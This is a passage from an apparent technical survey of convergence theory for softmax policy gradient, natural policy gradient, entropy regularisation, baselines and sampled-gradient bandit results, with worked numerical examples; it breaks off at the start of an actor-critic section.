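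*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* proves linear convergence for a wider range of constant step sizes. With the same bonus, natural policy gradient converges at a rate that does not depend on p_min. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the linear rate to certain policies with linear features.

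### Why the bonus can help with exact gradients

With exact gradients, exploration is unnecessary, so the bonus helps by changing the shape of the objective. Without the bonus, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the error δ, which gives the 1/t rate. With it, Mei and colleagues prove that the gradient is at least a constant multiple of √δ, so each update removes a fixed share of the error. This is because the bonus moves the optimum from infinity to finite logits, where the objective curves downwards.

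However, the two rates describe progress towards different targets. A two-armed bandit with rewards 1 and 0.9 shows both effects. Let x be the better arm's logit minus the other's. Each update changes x by 2η × π(1−π) × (0.1 − τx), where π is the better arm's probability, so x settles at 0.1/τ. The table uses η = 2/5 and treats the steps as small.

| | No bonus | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
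| Final probability of the worse arm | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.27 |
| Final loss of expected reward | 0 | 0.0000045 | 0.027 |
| Updates for the better arm to go from 0.001 to ½ | 12,700 | 8,000 | 1,900 |
| Updates, near the end, to bring x ten times closer to its limit | no finite limit | 6.3 million | 145 |

The higher temperature shortens the plateau most. The bonus adds −τx to the reward gap of 0.1, and because x starts at −6.9, the gradient is at first almost eight times as large as it would be without the bonus. The gradient still contains the factor π(1−π), so the plateau is still long if the initial policy is bad enough.

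At τ = 0.01 the final approach is extremely slow, but by then almost nothing is left to gain. The bonus can even slow learning. Gradient ascent from a uniform policy reaches a loss of 0.001 after about 1,350 updates without a bonus and 2,100 with τ = 0.01, because the bonus keeps pulling the policy back towards uniform.

In an MDP, the altered optimum's value under the original objective is at most τ log |A|/(1−γ) below the best possible, because no policy can collect more than that in bonuses. Keeping this bound at 0.1 with 4 actions and γ = 0.9 requires τ of about 0.007. At that temperature, exp(−gap/τ) is about 10⁻⁶⁰ for a Q-value gap of 1.

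### Removing the bias

Mei and colleagues propose two ways to reach the original optimum, and analyse both only for bandits. The first uses the bonus until the best arm is the most likely, then switches it off, after which the 5K²/t bound for a uniform start applies. In the two-armed example, starting from 0.001, the first stage takes 1,900 updates at τ = 0.1, and plain gradient ascent then needs another 1,350 to reach a loss of 0.001. Plain gradient ascent alone takes about 14,000.

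The proven length of the first stage is of order e^(1/τ) × log((τ+1)/Δ), where Δ is the gap between the best two arms. At τ = 0.1 the exponential is 22,000, and at τ = 0.01 it is 3 × 10⁴³. The altered optimum ranks the best arm first at every temperature, so a high temperature shortens the first stage without changing which arm ranks first. But a very high temperature returns the policy to uniform, and with exact gradients one could have started there instead. Mei and colleagues expect the scheme to be more useful with noisy gradients, where a uniform start is not enough, but they do not analyse that case. The right time to switch also depends on Δ, which is unknown, so they suggest watching for the policy to stop changing.

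The second way lowers the temperature continuously, as τ = αΔ/log t for a constant α. The bias is then of order t^(−1/α), and the remaining error is at most a multiple of

log t / exp(sum of the smallest action probabilities over all updates so far).

The proof cannot go further here because convergence to the best arm sends the smallest probability to zero, and the sum of these probabilities over time may stop growing. Mei and colleagues conjecture that the error can fall like log t/t^(1/α), which is faster than 1/t when α is below 1, and their simulations show such cases. Their bound cannot confirm the conjecture, because if the error falls faster than 1/t by some power of t, the smallest probabilities have a finite sum and the bound does not go to zero.

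Aghaei (2025), in *Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient*, removes the need to know Δ. The algorithm halves the temperature in stages, running each stage until its optimisation error is about as small as the bias. If the squared constant in the √δ inequality is proportional to τ^p throughout training, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε^p updates in total. For p = 1, this matches the 1/ε rate of plain gradient ascent.

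Aghaei supports the assumption with experiments but does not prove it. As stated, it fails for two arms. As the policy approaches the altered optimum at a fixed temperature, the squared gradient divided by the error tends to about 4τ × exp(−Δ/τ), which falls faster than any power of τ as τ goes to zero. But a stage only has to bring the error down to about τ, so a weaker assumption might be enough.

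The experiments use exact gradients, 10 arms and 50 random reward vectors per setting. When the initial policy is uniform, the staged method performs about as well as plain gradient ascent. When the initial policy puts more than 99.99% of its probability on the worst arm, the staged method does better because the bonus moves it off the plateau. With τ fixed at 0.1, the policy also leaves the plateau quickly but never reaches the optimum. The staged method still has constants to tune, which Aghaei chose by grid search on separate bandits.

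### States that the policy rarely visits

With the entropy bonus, a policy with finite logits is stationary only if its soft advantage is zero for every action in every state it can reach. A stationary policy that can reach every state is therefore optimal for the objective that includes the bonus. The bonus removes local optima such as always playing L in the two-state example, even when every episode starts on the left.

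This helps little when a state is hard to reach, because the gradient there still contains the factor d(s). On the 600-state chain, the reward has almost no influence on the updates, while the bonus keeps pulling the policy towards uniform. The log barrier acts equally in all states, but in unvisited ones it only makes the actions equally likely. Its guarantee also contains D, which is infinite on the chain, so the required λ is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

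## Natural policy gradient and other changes to the update

The log barrier and the entropy bonus speed up softmax gradient ascent by changing the objective. Natural policy gradient (NPG), which Kakade introduced in 2001, keeps the objective and changes the step. In the softmax gradient component, 1/(1−γ) × d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s,a), the factors d(s) and π(a|s) can be tiny even when the advantage A(s,a) is large. NPG removes both factors from the update.

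### How the Fisher matrix cancels the small factors

Natural policy gradient (NPG) multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, the average of ∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there. F measures how strongly a small parameter change affects the policy's behaviour, so its inverse enlarges the steps for parameters with little effect, such as the logits of rare actions.

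For a tabular softmax policy, F has one block per state, d(s) × (diag(π) − ππᵀ), where π is the vector of action probabilities in s. The NPG step w must satisfy F × w = gradient. If we try w(s,a) = A(s,a)/(1−γ), the entry of F × w for action a in state s is

1/(1−γ) × d(s) × π(a|s) × (A(s,a) − Σ over b of π(b|s) × A(s,b)).

The sum is zero because a policy's advantages average to zero, so the entry equals the gradient component and w is the right step. (Adding the same number to all logits of a state changes no probability, so w is unique only up to such shifts.) With step size η, the update is

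new π(a|s) = π(a|s) × exp(η × A(s,a)/(1−γ)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Online learning has long used the same rule under the name multiplicative weights.

The three-armed bandit with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 shows the effect of removing π(a|s). From the slow start (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) with η = 2/5, every NPG update multiplies the ratio of the best arm's probability to the second-best arm's by exp(0.04), however small both probabilities are. The best arm's probability passes ½ after 41 updates instead of 7,600, and the error falls to 0.001 after about 155 updates instead of 9,100.

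The two-state example shows the effect of removing d(s). Suppose every episode starts on the left and the policy plays R with probability 0.1 in both states. Under plain gradient ascent with small steps, the probability of moving right fell to about 9 × 10⁻⁸ before it recovered. Under NPG with η = 0.1, it falls to 0.006 after four updates and passes ½ at the eighth. The policy hardly visits the right state during these updates, but this doesn't slow the changes to the logits there.

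### A bound without the number of states

Agarwal and colleagues prove that NPG with exact advantages, started from the uniform policy, satisfies after T updates

V\*(ρ) − V(ρ) ≤ (log |A|/η + 1/(1−γ)²) / T.

If the step size η is at least (1−γ)² log |A|, 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates suffice for an error of ε. This bound does not depend on the number of states or the mismatch coefficient, and it holds for every start distribution ρ at once because ρ does not appear in the update.

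The proof starts by taking logarithms of the update, which gives A(s,a)/(1−γ) = (1/η) × (log new π(a|s) − log π(a|s) + log Z(s)). Let π\* be a deterministic optimal policy that takes action a\*(s) in state s.

1. Insert this expression into the performance difference lemma with π\* as the new policy. The gap before an update is then 1/η times the average, over d\*, of the increase in log π(a\*(s)|s) plus log Z(s).
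2. Insert it again with the updated policy as the new one. Since log Z(s) is never negative and d(s) ≥ (1−γ) × (weight of s in the start distribution), the value from any start distribution ν rises by at least (1−γ)/η times the average of log Z(s) over ν. Choosing ν = d\* bounds the log Z term in step 1 by the rise in V(d\*), divided by 1−γ.
3. Sum over T updates. The increases in log π(a\*(s)|s) add up to at most log |A|, because this logarithm starts at −log |A| and cannot exceed 0. The rises in V(d\*) add up to at most 1/(1−γ), which contributes 1/(1−γ)².
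4. Step 2 also shows that no state's value ever falls, so the last gap is at most the average of all T gaps.

The natural policy gradient bound does not contain the optimal-action probability c. If training starts from a policy other than the uniform one, the average of log(1/π(a\*(s)|s)) at the start replaces log |A|. If the initial probability of the optimal action is one in a million in every state, this average is 13.8, while the 1/c² factor in the softmax gradient bound is at least 10¹².

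The NPG bound grows in proportion to the horizon. For an error of 1% of the largest possible value, it is 2,000 updates at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound also covers the MDPs on which Li and colleagues proved that softmax gradient ascent can take doubly exponential time. If their rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, NPG needs at most about 570,000 updates at γ = 0.99 to reach the error of 0.07 used in their result, whatever the number of states.

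### What exact advantages conceal

The bound also applies to the 600-state chain, where it guarantees an error of at most 1% of the horizon within 120,000 NPG updates. But a learner that follows the uniform policy from state 0 would in practice never reach the reward, so it would never observe the advantages these updates use. The exact advantage of stepping forward from the last state before the reward already contains the information that exploration would have to find.

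Agarwal and colleagues also describe the NPG step as the solution to a regression problem. The step is w/(1−γ), where w minimises the average of (w · ∇log π(a|s) − A(s,a))² over the states and actions that the policy visits. A tabular policy can fit every advantage exactly, so the weights d(s) × π(a|s) in this average make no difference. They do matter with limited data, because the estimates are worst for the states and actions that the policy rarely visits. Small values of d(s) and π(a|s), which made the ordinary gradient small, therefore make the NPG step noisy. NPG with sampled actions can even settle permanently on a worse action.

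### Policy mirror descent and geometric rates

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* describes the NPG update as a compromise. In each state, the new policy is the distribution p that maximises

k × Σ over a of p(a) × Q(s,a) − KL(p ‖ π), with k = η/(1−γ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from the current policy π. As k grows, the penalty loses importance and the update approaches policy iteration. Replacing KL with another distance of a suitable kind gives other members of the family known as policy mirror descent. Half the squared Euclidean distance, for example, gives projected ascent without the weights d(s).

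With a constant step size η, no rate faster than 1/T can hold for all MDPs at once. In a two-armed bandit with reward gap Δ and a uniform start, the error after T updates is exactly Δ/(1 + exp(ηΔT)). For any T, a bandit with Δ = 1/(ηT) therefore has an error of about 0.27/(ηT). But on any fixed bandit, the error eventually shrinks geometrically.

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* proves the same for MDPs. At every constant step size, each update multiplies the largest error over all states by at most

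1 − (1−γ) × C/(1 + C),

where C is the smallest value, over states, of π(currently best actions|s) × (exp(k × gap) − 1), and the gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-value. Close to the optimum, the optimal actions and their gap take over this role. C stays above a positive constant throughout training, but like c it depends on the whole run and has no formula. With two arms that pay 1 and 0, the expression is exact. From a probability of 0.001 for the better arm and k = 1, the first update reduces the error by only 0.2%, while late updates reduce it by 63%. NPG still needs only seven updates to bring the better arm to ½, where plain gradient ascent with the same step size needs about 500. However large the step, the guaranteed factor is never below γ, the rate of policy iteration. Johnson and colleagues proved in 2023 that this is the best rate that policy mirror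 descent can guarantee.

An entropy bonus with temperature τ removes the dependence on C. The update becomes

new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^(1 − ητ/(1−γ)) × exp(η × Q(s,a)/(1−γ)),

where Q now includes the bonuses. Cen, Cheng and colleagues proved in 2022 that from a uniform start, with η at most (1−γ)/τ, the largest error in the altered objective after T updates is at most 15(1 + τ log |A|)/(1−γ) × (1 − ητ)^(T−1), as Cen and Chi report. At the largest allowed step the factor is γ, whatever the temperature. In the two-state example with τ = 0.1, the guarantee for plain gradient ascent with the bonus was a reduction of at most 5 × 10⁻²⁴ per update, and here it is 10%.

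The bonus still moves the optimum, but a small τ no longer slows the method down, so we can choose τ to make the bias half of the accepted error. With 4 actions and the same 1% error as before, this gives the third row of the table. The row for projected gradient ascent also assumes 100 states and a mismatch coefficient of 10.

| Guaranteed number of exact updates | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
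| Projected gradient ascent, original bound | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| NPG, constant step | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| NPG with entropy bonus, largest allowed step | about 80 | about 800 |
| Policy iteration | 44 | 459 |

At the largest step, the exponent on the old policy is zero, so the old probabilities drop out of the update, which becomes a smoothed form of policy iteration. Much of the gain therefore comes from moving closer to dynamic programming. The reason to prefer a smaller step is that it is more robust to error. A small error in Q can make policy iteration switch actions, but it only slightly changes the probabilities that a finite NPG step produces.

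### Problems with a fixed number of steps

Until 2026 these rates covered only discounted problems. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, treat episodes of H steps, with a separate policy table for each step and transition probabilities that may also vary by step. With exact Q-values, a uniform initial policy and a constant η of at least log |A|/(H−h+1), where η multiplies Q directly, the error from step h onwards after T updates is at most 2(H−h+1)²/T. The squared number of remaining steps replaces the squared effective horizon. They do not know whether the square is necessary.

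If the step size grows by a factor of H/(H−1) per update, the error over the whole episode shrinks geometrically, by a factor of 1 − 1/ϑ. The coefficient ϑ measures mismatch and lies between H and H|S| when the analysis uses uniform starts. With known dynamics, however, backward induction finds the optimal policy exactly in one pass over the H steps. Barua and Khodadadian therefore claim no computational advantage and present the result as a baseline for versions that learn from samples.

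### Escort and Hadamard policies

NPG keeps the softmax and changes the gradient. One can also keep the ordinary gradient and replace the softmax. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) names two defects of the softmax gradient as the motive, slow convergence and sensitivity to the initial parameters. In a second paper from 2020, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei and colleagues proposed the escort transform as a remedy. The formula, as *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives it, is

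π(a|s) = |θ(s,a)|^p / Σ over b of |θ(s,b)|^p, with p ≥ 1.

For a small gradient step, the relative growth of an action's probability is proportional to d(s) × π(a|s)^(1−2/p) × A(s,a). As p grows, the exponent on π(a|s) approaches 1, which is its value under the softmax. At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so a rare action's probability grows at the same relative rate as that of a common action with the same advantage.

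Liu, Chen and Wei (2023), in *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient under Hadamard Parameterization*, study a version of the case p = 2 in which the parameters of each state form a vector of length 1 and π(a|s) = θ(s,a)². After each gradient step the algorithm rescales the vector to length 1. The probabilities then change according to

new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × (1 + 2η × d(s) × A(s,a)/(1−γ))².

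For small steps, this is the NPG update with step size 4d(s)η instead of η. In the three-armed bandit with η = 2/5, the best arm's probability reaches ½ after 12 updates from the slow start. This is faster than NPG because the effective step is about four times as large.

Liu and colleagues assume exact gradients, μ(s) > 0 in every state, nonzero initial parameters and a step size below (1−γ)²/2, which keeps the squared bracket from changing sign. They prove convergence to the optimal value at a rate of order 1/(λ × (1−γ)⁴ × t × (min μ(s))²), where λ is the smallest total probability that the policy gives to optimal actions in any state during training. The error shrinks geometrically from some later update on. The earlier bound by Mei and colleagues had 1/(1−γ)⁶ and explicit factors of |S| and |A|. The newer bound has no explicit factors of |S| or |A|, but 1/(min μ(s))² equals |S|² when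 starts are uniform. It also improves on the softmax bound because λ is not squared. However, λ still depends on the run, so the theorem does not rule out long plateaus.

The visitation factor d(s) also remains. Liu and colleagues compared the methods at equal step sizes on random problems with γ = 0.9. Their method was fastest on a ten-armed bandit, but NPG was fastest on an MDP with 50 states, where d(s) is often small.

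### Gating out harmful actions

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep the softmax and change the weight of each action's contribution to the gradient. The update in state s is the sum over actions of

w(s,a) × π(a|s) × A(s,a) × ∇log π(a|s), with w(s,a) = σ(−A(s,a) × log π(a|s) / T),

where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and T is a temperature. A rare action with a positive advantage gets a weight near 1. One with a negative advantage gets a weight of at most π(a|s)^(|A(s,a)|/T), which vanishes as the action becomes rarer. In the limit T = 0, only actions with a positive advantage count.

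The gate addresses the cause of the plateau in the three-armed bandit. While the worst arm keeps some probability, its negative term mostly raises the logit of the dominant arm. If q is the worst arm's probability, the best arm needs a probability of at least 4q to gain on a dominant second-best arm under plain gradient ascent. With the gate at T = 0, it needs only about 4q², so at q = 0.05 the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.01. Mei and Osband describe the region where the best arm still loses ground as having measure zero, but its area is positive, although it is thin near the corner.

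The theory covers two different algorithms:

- For the gated gradient itself, in bandits and with infinitely small steps, the paper bounds the time to escape from a suboptimal arm j. Let ε₀ be the initial probability of all other arms together. If ε₀ is small and the best arm has at least a share 1/K of it, the T = 0 policy leaves the neighbourhood of j, or raises the best arm's probability to that of arm j, within 4K/(Δε₀) × log(π(j)/π(best)). Here Δ is the reward gap between the best arm and j, and the probabilities are the initial ones. The logarithm is small, but the factor 1/ε₀ still grows as the policy concentrates on the wrong arm.
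- The theorems about convergence to the optimum at a rate of 1/t, for both bandits and MDPs, concern a discrete update that multiplies π(a|s) by the exponential of the gated advantage. That update has no factor π(a|s) in the exponent. At T = 0 it is NPG with the negative advantages set to zero, so the theorems do not establish the same rate for the gated softmax gradient. For MDPs they also assume a unique optimal policy, a small step size and a positive lower bound on the visitation of every state.

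In simulations of a three-armed bandit, Mei and Osband reduced the gap Δ between the best two arms from 0.5 to 0.01. The escape time grew faster than in proportion to 1/Δ under plain gradient ascent, and roughly in proportion to 1/Δ with the gate. They also tested a neural network that classifies handwritten digits and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. They trained it towards a single wrong digit for up to 10,000 steps, then measured how well it recovered. With the gate, it recovered about equally well however long the mistraining lasted, whereas plain policy gradient did worse after longer mistraining.

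Ignoring bad outcomes can also do harm. In an example from the same paper, one shared parameter sets the probability of an action in two equally likely states. The action's reward is +10 in one state and −100 in the other. Plain gradient ascent learns never to take the action. With the gate at T = 0, the −100 has almost no influence while the action is rare, and the policy settles on taking it with probability 1/11, for an average loss of about 4.1 per episode.

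## Estimating the gradient from samples

The rates in the last four sections assume an exact gradient. A learner that does not know the MDP has to estimate the gradient from the actions it takes, and each estimate changes which actions it takes next.

### The one-sample estimator

In a bandit, the learner draws an arm a′ from its policy, receives a reward R and changes every logit:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η × (1[a = a′] − π(a)) × R,

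where 1[a = a′] is 1 for the arm it drew and 0 for the others. With probability π(a) it draws arm a, and the logit of a changes by η(1 − π(a))R. With probability π(b) it draws another arm b, and the same logit changes by −ηπ(a)R. If r(a) is the mean reward of arm a and v the policy's expected reward, these changes average to

η × π(a) × (r(a) − v),

which is the exact gradient step. The estimator is therefore unbiased.

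In an MDP, the learner also needs a state drawn from d(s) and an estimate of Q(s,a). To get the state, it follows its policy and stops with probability 1−γ at each step. The state where it stops has the distribution d. To estimate Q, it takes an action there, continues in the same way until a second stop, and adds up the rewards since the first stop without discounting. The expected total is Q(s,a), because the learner collects the reward k steps after that action with probability γ^k. Multiplying the total by ∇log π(a|s)/(1−γ) gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. At γ = 0.9, each estimate takes 19 transitions on average.

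Practitioners often subtract a number b, called a baseline, from the reward. This does not change the average step because the derivatives of log π average to zero under the policy. In an MDP, b may depend on the state but not on the action.

### Why the exact-gradient theorems do not apply

With exact gradients and small steps, no update lowers the value of any state, and the optimal action's probability stays above some c > 0. Neither guarantee holds when the gradient is estimated from samples. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two arms that give rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the step size η is 2/5. The exact update raises the better arm's logit by 0.01. The sampled update raises it by 0.2 if the learner draws the better arm and lowers it by 0.18 if it draws the other.

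A streak of bad draws makes the policy unlikely to choose the better arm again. The smallest probability c that the policy gives this arm varies between runs, and no positive lower bound on c holds for all runs. Plain gradient ascent eventually recovers, but natural policy gradient (NPG) may not.

### A bandit on which sampled NPG fails

Sampled natural policy gradient (NPG) changes only the logit of the arm a′ it draws, by η(R − b)/π(a′). Dividing by π(a′) keeps the step correct on average, but the variance of the step grows without bound as π(a′) goes to zero.

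Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, study two arms that pay 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline turns these rewards into 2 and 1. Here x is the better arm's logit minus the other's, p is the better arm's probability, and α is the step size for x. Drawing the better arm raises x by 2α/p, and drawing the worse arm lowers it by α/(1−p), so each draw makes the drawn arm more likely.

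Suppose α = 0.5, the arms start equally likely and the learner draws the worse arm every time. Then x falls from 0 to −1, −1.68, −2.28 and −2.83, and the probability of drawing the worse arm rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.94. The probability that the learner draws the worse arm forever is the product of this infinite sequence of probabilities, which is 0.24.

The product is positive because x falls by at least α per draw, so p shrinks geometrically and has a finite sum over all future draws. The chance depends strongly on the step size:

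| Step size α | Chance of never trying the better arm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 41% |

With exact gradients, NPG finds the better arm at all of these step sizes. The chance of ending on the worse arm is higher than the table shows, because a run can also sample the better arm a few times and then stop sampling it. Chung and colleagues ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, with the same rewards and baseline. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 trials settled on the worse arm.

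Under plain gradient ascent on x, drawing the worse arm lowers x by only αp. If the worse arm is drawn every time, the better arm's probability falls like 1/(αt). The sum of these probabilities over t is infinite, so the chance of never trying the better arm is zero.

### The trade-off between speed and certainty

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) turns this comparison into a general criterion. An algorithm's committal rate for an arm a is the largest exponent κ for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ when the algorithm draws a forever. Plain softmax gradient ascent has κ = 1, and sampled NPG has κ = ∞. If κ exceeds 1 for any suboptimal arm, the algorithm has a positive probability of drawing that arm forever.

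A fast algorithm needs a large κ for the best arm, and if the best arm is not known in advance, the other arms get the same κ. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that if drawing the best arm never lowers its probability, such an algorithm cannot both converge to the optimum with probability 1 and do so faster than 1/t. NPG converges geometrically with exact gradients, but at that speed it risks missing the optimum when the learner samples. Averaging a fixed number of draws per update does not remove this trade-off. The paper assumes noiseless rewards, so the failures come entirely from which arms are drawn.

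One remedy is to run the fast algorithm several times and keep the best result. If 22% of runs get stuck, as in the worst case above, the chance that five independent runs all get stuck is 0.05%.

### What a baseline changes

Chung and colleagues show that variance reduction, the usual textbook justification for baselines, does not fully explain their effect. In their two-armed bandit, any fixed baseline b between 0 and 1 makes x rise whichever arm the learner draws. The minimum-variance baseline is b = 1 − p, which makes every update equal to α. Adding ε to this baseline gives the same variance as subtracting ε, but different behaviour. The policy converges to the better arm if b is less than 1 away from the minimum-variance baseline, but can settle on the worse arm if b is more than 1 below it.

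Minimising variance can even keep the policy from converging to the best arm. In a bandit with three arms whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, the minimum-variance baseline can lie below 0.7. Drawing the second arm then makes that arm more likely, and the policy may converge to it. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives a gradient estimate with larger variance but leads to the best arm with probability 1. However, choosing such a baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards.

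The usual baseline is the policy's expected reward v. As the policy concentrates on an arm a, r(a) − v shrinks in proportion to 1 − π(a), so the steps get smaller before the policy becomes deterministic. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that sampled NPG with this baseline converges to the optimum at a rate of order 1/t, even though the variance of its gradient estimates remains unbounded. The theorem requires the exact v, but practical algorithms use a learned estimate.

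An estimated baseline can also slow learning. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested plain gradient ascent on a ten-armed bandit, using the running average of past rewards as the baseline. When the best arm started with a probability of 0.02 or 0.03, learning was slower than without a baseline. The learner mostly drew one inferior arm, so the average stayed close to that arm's reward, and the reward from an occasional draw of the best arm was only slightly above it.

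Chung and colleagues also tried perturbed baselines on a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms, using sampled NPG with exact action-values. With the baseline shifted down by 1, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal. With higher baselines, the agent got better returns but didn't fully converge.

Another remedy is to draw actions from a separate distribution and correct for the difference. If that distribution gives every arm a probability of at least ε_t at step t, and t × ε_t² goes to infinity, sampled NPG converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline. The drawback is that the learner must keep trying arms it estimates to be worse.

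### Plain gradient ascent on bandits

Standard analyses of noisy gradients assume the noise stays at a constant level, so they require a learning rate that shrinks to zero. Mei, Zhong and colleagues found that for softmax bandits the noise fades by itself. When one arm has nearly all the probability, drawing it barely changes the logits, and the learner rarely draws any other arm. For rewards between −1 and 1, the average squared length of the sampled gradient is at most 8K^(3/2)/Δ² times the length of the exact gradient, where K is the number of arms and Δ is the smallest gap between any two mean rewards.

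A constant learning rate of Δ²/(40K^(3/2)) is therefore small enough for each update to raise the expected reward on average. With this rate the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1. The paper also bounds the expected error after t updates by

80 × K^(3/2) / (Δ² × E[c²] × t),

where E[c²] is the average over runs of the squared smallest probability of the best arm. For the three arms that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the learning rate is 0.00005, about 8,000 times smaller than the 2/5 used with exact gradients. From a uniform start, c is at most 1/3, so the bound requires at least 370 million draws for an error of 0.001.

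Baudry and colleagues found a gap in the proof of this rate. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, expects the corrected argument to add only logarithmic factors.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, if no two arms have the same mean reward. The main task is to show that the learner never stops trying the best arm:

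1. If the learner draws an arm only finitely often, that arm's logit stays bounded. With probability 1, the number of draws is finite exactly when the arm's probabilities have a finite sum over time. An update in which the learner draws a different arm moves the logit by at most η × π(a) × |R|, so these movements have a finite sum too.
2. The learner draws at least two arms infinitely often. If it drew only one, all other logits would stay bounded, and so would this one, because the sum of the logits never changes. Every arm's probability would then stay above a positive constant, and the learner would draw every arm infinitely often.
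3. The best arm is one of them. Suppose it is not, and let i be the worst arm that the learner draws infinitely often. The expected reward eventually exceeds r(i), so the logit of i tends to fall and stays bounded above. The best arm's logit is bounded by step 1. The probability of i is then at most a constant times the best arm's, so it has a finite sum, which contradicts the choice of i.
4. The logit of the worst arm in this group goes to minus infinity. The expected reward then rises above the reward of the next-worst arm, whose logit falls in turn, until only the best arm remains.

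Steps 3 and 4 also need a concentration inequality to show that, over a long run, the expected changes in a logit outweigh the accumulated noise. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies with linear features that satisfy certain conditions.

### How long convergence takes

Beyond convergence, the theorem for arbitrary learning rates shows only that the average error falls like log T/T after some time that depends on the run. It does not bound the time to convergence. Suppose two equally likely arms give rewards of 1 and 0.5, and η = 100. If the first draw is the worse arm, the better arm's probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻²². The policy still converges with probability 1, but the learner will on average need more than 10²¹ draws before it tries the better arm.

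The experiments in *Small steps no more* show a milder form of this. On a four-armed bandit, all ten runs converged quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. At a rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from the optimum after a million draws, and at 1,000, three in ten were. The runs that converged ended with smaller errors at the higher rates.

Later work measures regret, the total reward lost compared with always drawing the best arm. An error of order 1/t corresponds to regret of order log n after n draws. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) shows that with two arms there is a sharp threshold for η, proportional to the reward gap. Regret is logarithmic on every bandit when η is below the threshold, but can grow like a power of n when η is above it. For K arms, Lattimore derives from their work that if η exceeds 3 log 3/(K−1), regret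 grows at least like n^(2/3) on some bandit. With ten arms this limit is 0.37, below 2/5.

Lattimore's own theorem holds at every finite n. If Δ is now the gap between the best arm and the next, and Δ_max the gap between the best and the worst, a learning rate η of at most Δ²/(120 × Δ_max × log(nK)) gives regret of order K × log n × log K/η. For the three arms above, this bound exceeds the largest possible regret until n is about ten million, even without the unstated constant. His *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) showed that, in a continuous-time version of the problem, a learning rate equal to a large multiple of Δ² can make regret grow in proportion to n.

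Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits in Diffusion Environment*, nevertheless obtain logarithmic regret with learning rates of order 1/K. Their continuous-time bound also has a term that is constant in the number of draws but grows exponentially with the number of arms. With ten arms and gaps between 0.1 and 0.9, this term contains a factor of at least 10⁸, so the logarithmic growth may begin too late to matter.

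### Sampled gradients in MDPs

For episodes of H steps, *Beyond Stationarity* extends its exact-gradient results to sampled gradients. Each update averages the gradient estimate over a batch of episodes. The proof compares the sampled run with the exact-gradient run from the same initial logits. While the two stay close, the optimal action's probability cannot fall far below its value c in the exact run. The proof keeps them close with high probability over N updates by using a step size that scales as 1/√N and a batch size that scales as N³.

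| | All steps trained at once | Trained from the last step backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | grow like H¹⁰ | grow like H⁷ |
| Episodes per update | grow like H³⁰ | grow like H²⁰ |

Suppose H = 5, with two equally likely states at each step, two actions and rewards between 0 and 1. For backward training from a uniform policy, the bounds require 6 × 10¹⁰ updates for the first step's policy alone, each using about 10³⁷ episodes, to bring the error below 0.5 with probability 0.9. The paper calls its bounds far from tight and irrelevant for practical implementations, but they establish that softmax gradient ascent can reach the optimum without exact gradients or a penalty.

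Ding, Zhang and Lavaei had earlier used a similar argument for discounted MDPs with an entropy bonus. The bonus places the optimum at finite logits, so they could measure a run's distance from the optimum itself and choose step sizes and batch sizes that keep the run close to it. According to the comparison in Mei, Zhong and colleagues, their method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies to the objective that includes the bonus.

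Other sample-complexity results for MDPs use a log barrier, truncated gradients or extra assumptions about the noise. None of these theorems covers plain softmax gradient ascent with one trajectory per update and a constant learning rate in a general MDP. *Small steps no more* lists extending its bandit result to that setting as future work. Its proof ranks the arms by fixed mean rewards, but in an MDP the action-values change with the policy in other states.

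## Learning the critic and the actor together

The estimator in the last section runs the policy to a random stopping point for every action-value it needs and uses each estimate only once. An actor-critic method keeps a table of estimated action-values, the critic, and corrects one entry after each transition. This saves data, but every change to the policy, the actor, makes the table slightly out of date.

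### A tabular actor-critic step by step

Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, analyse one of the simplest algorithms of this kind. Let Q̂ be the critic's table, η the actor's step size and β the critic's. Each update has four steps:

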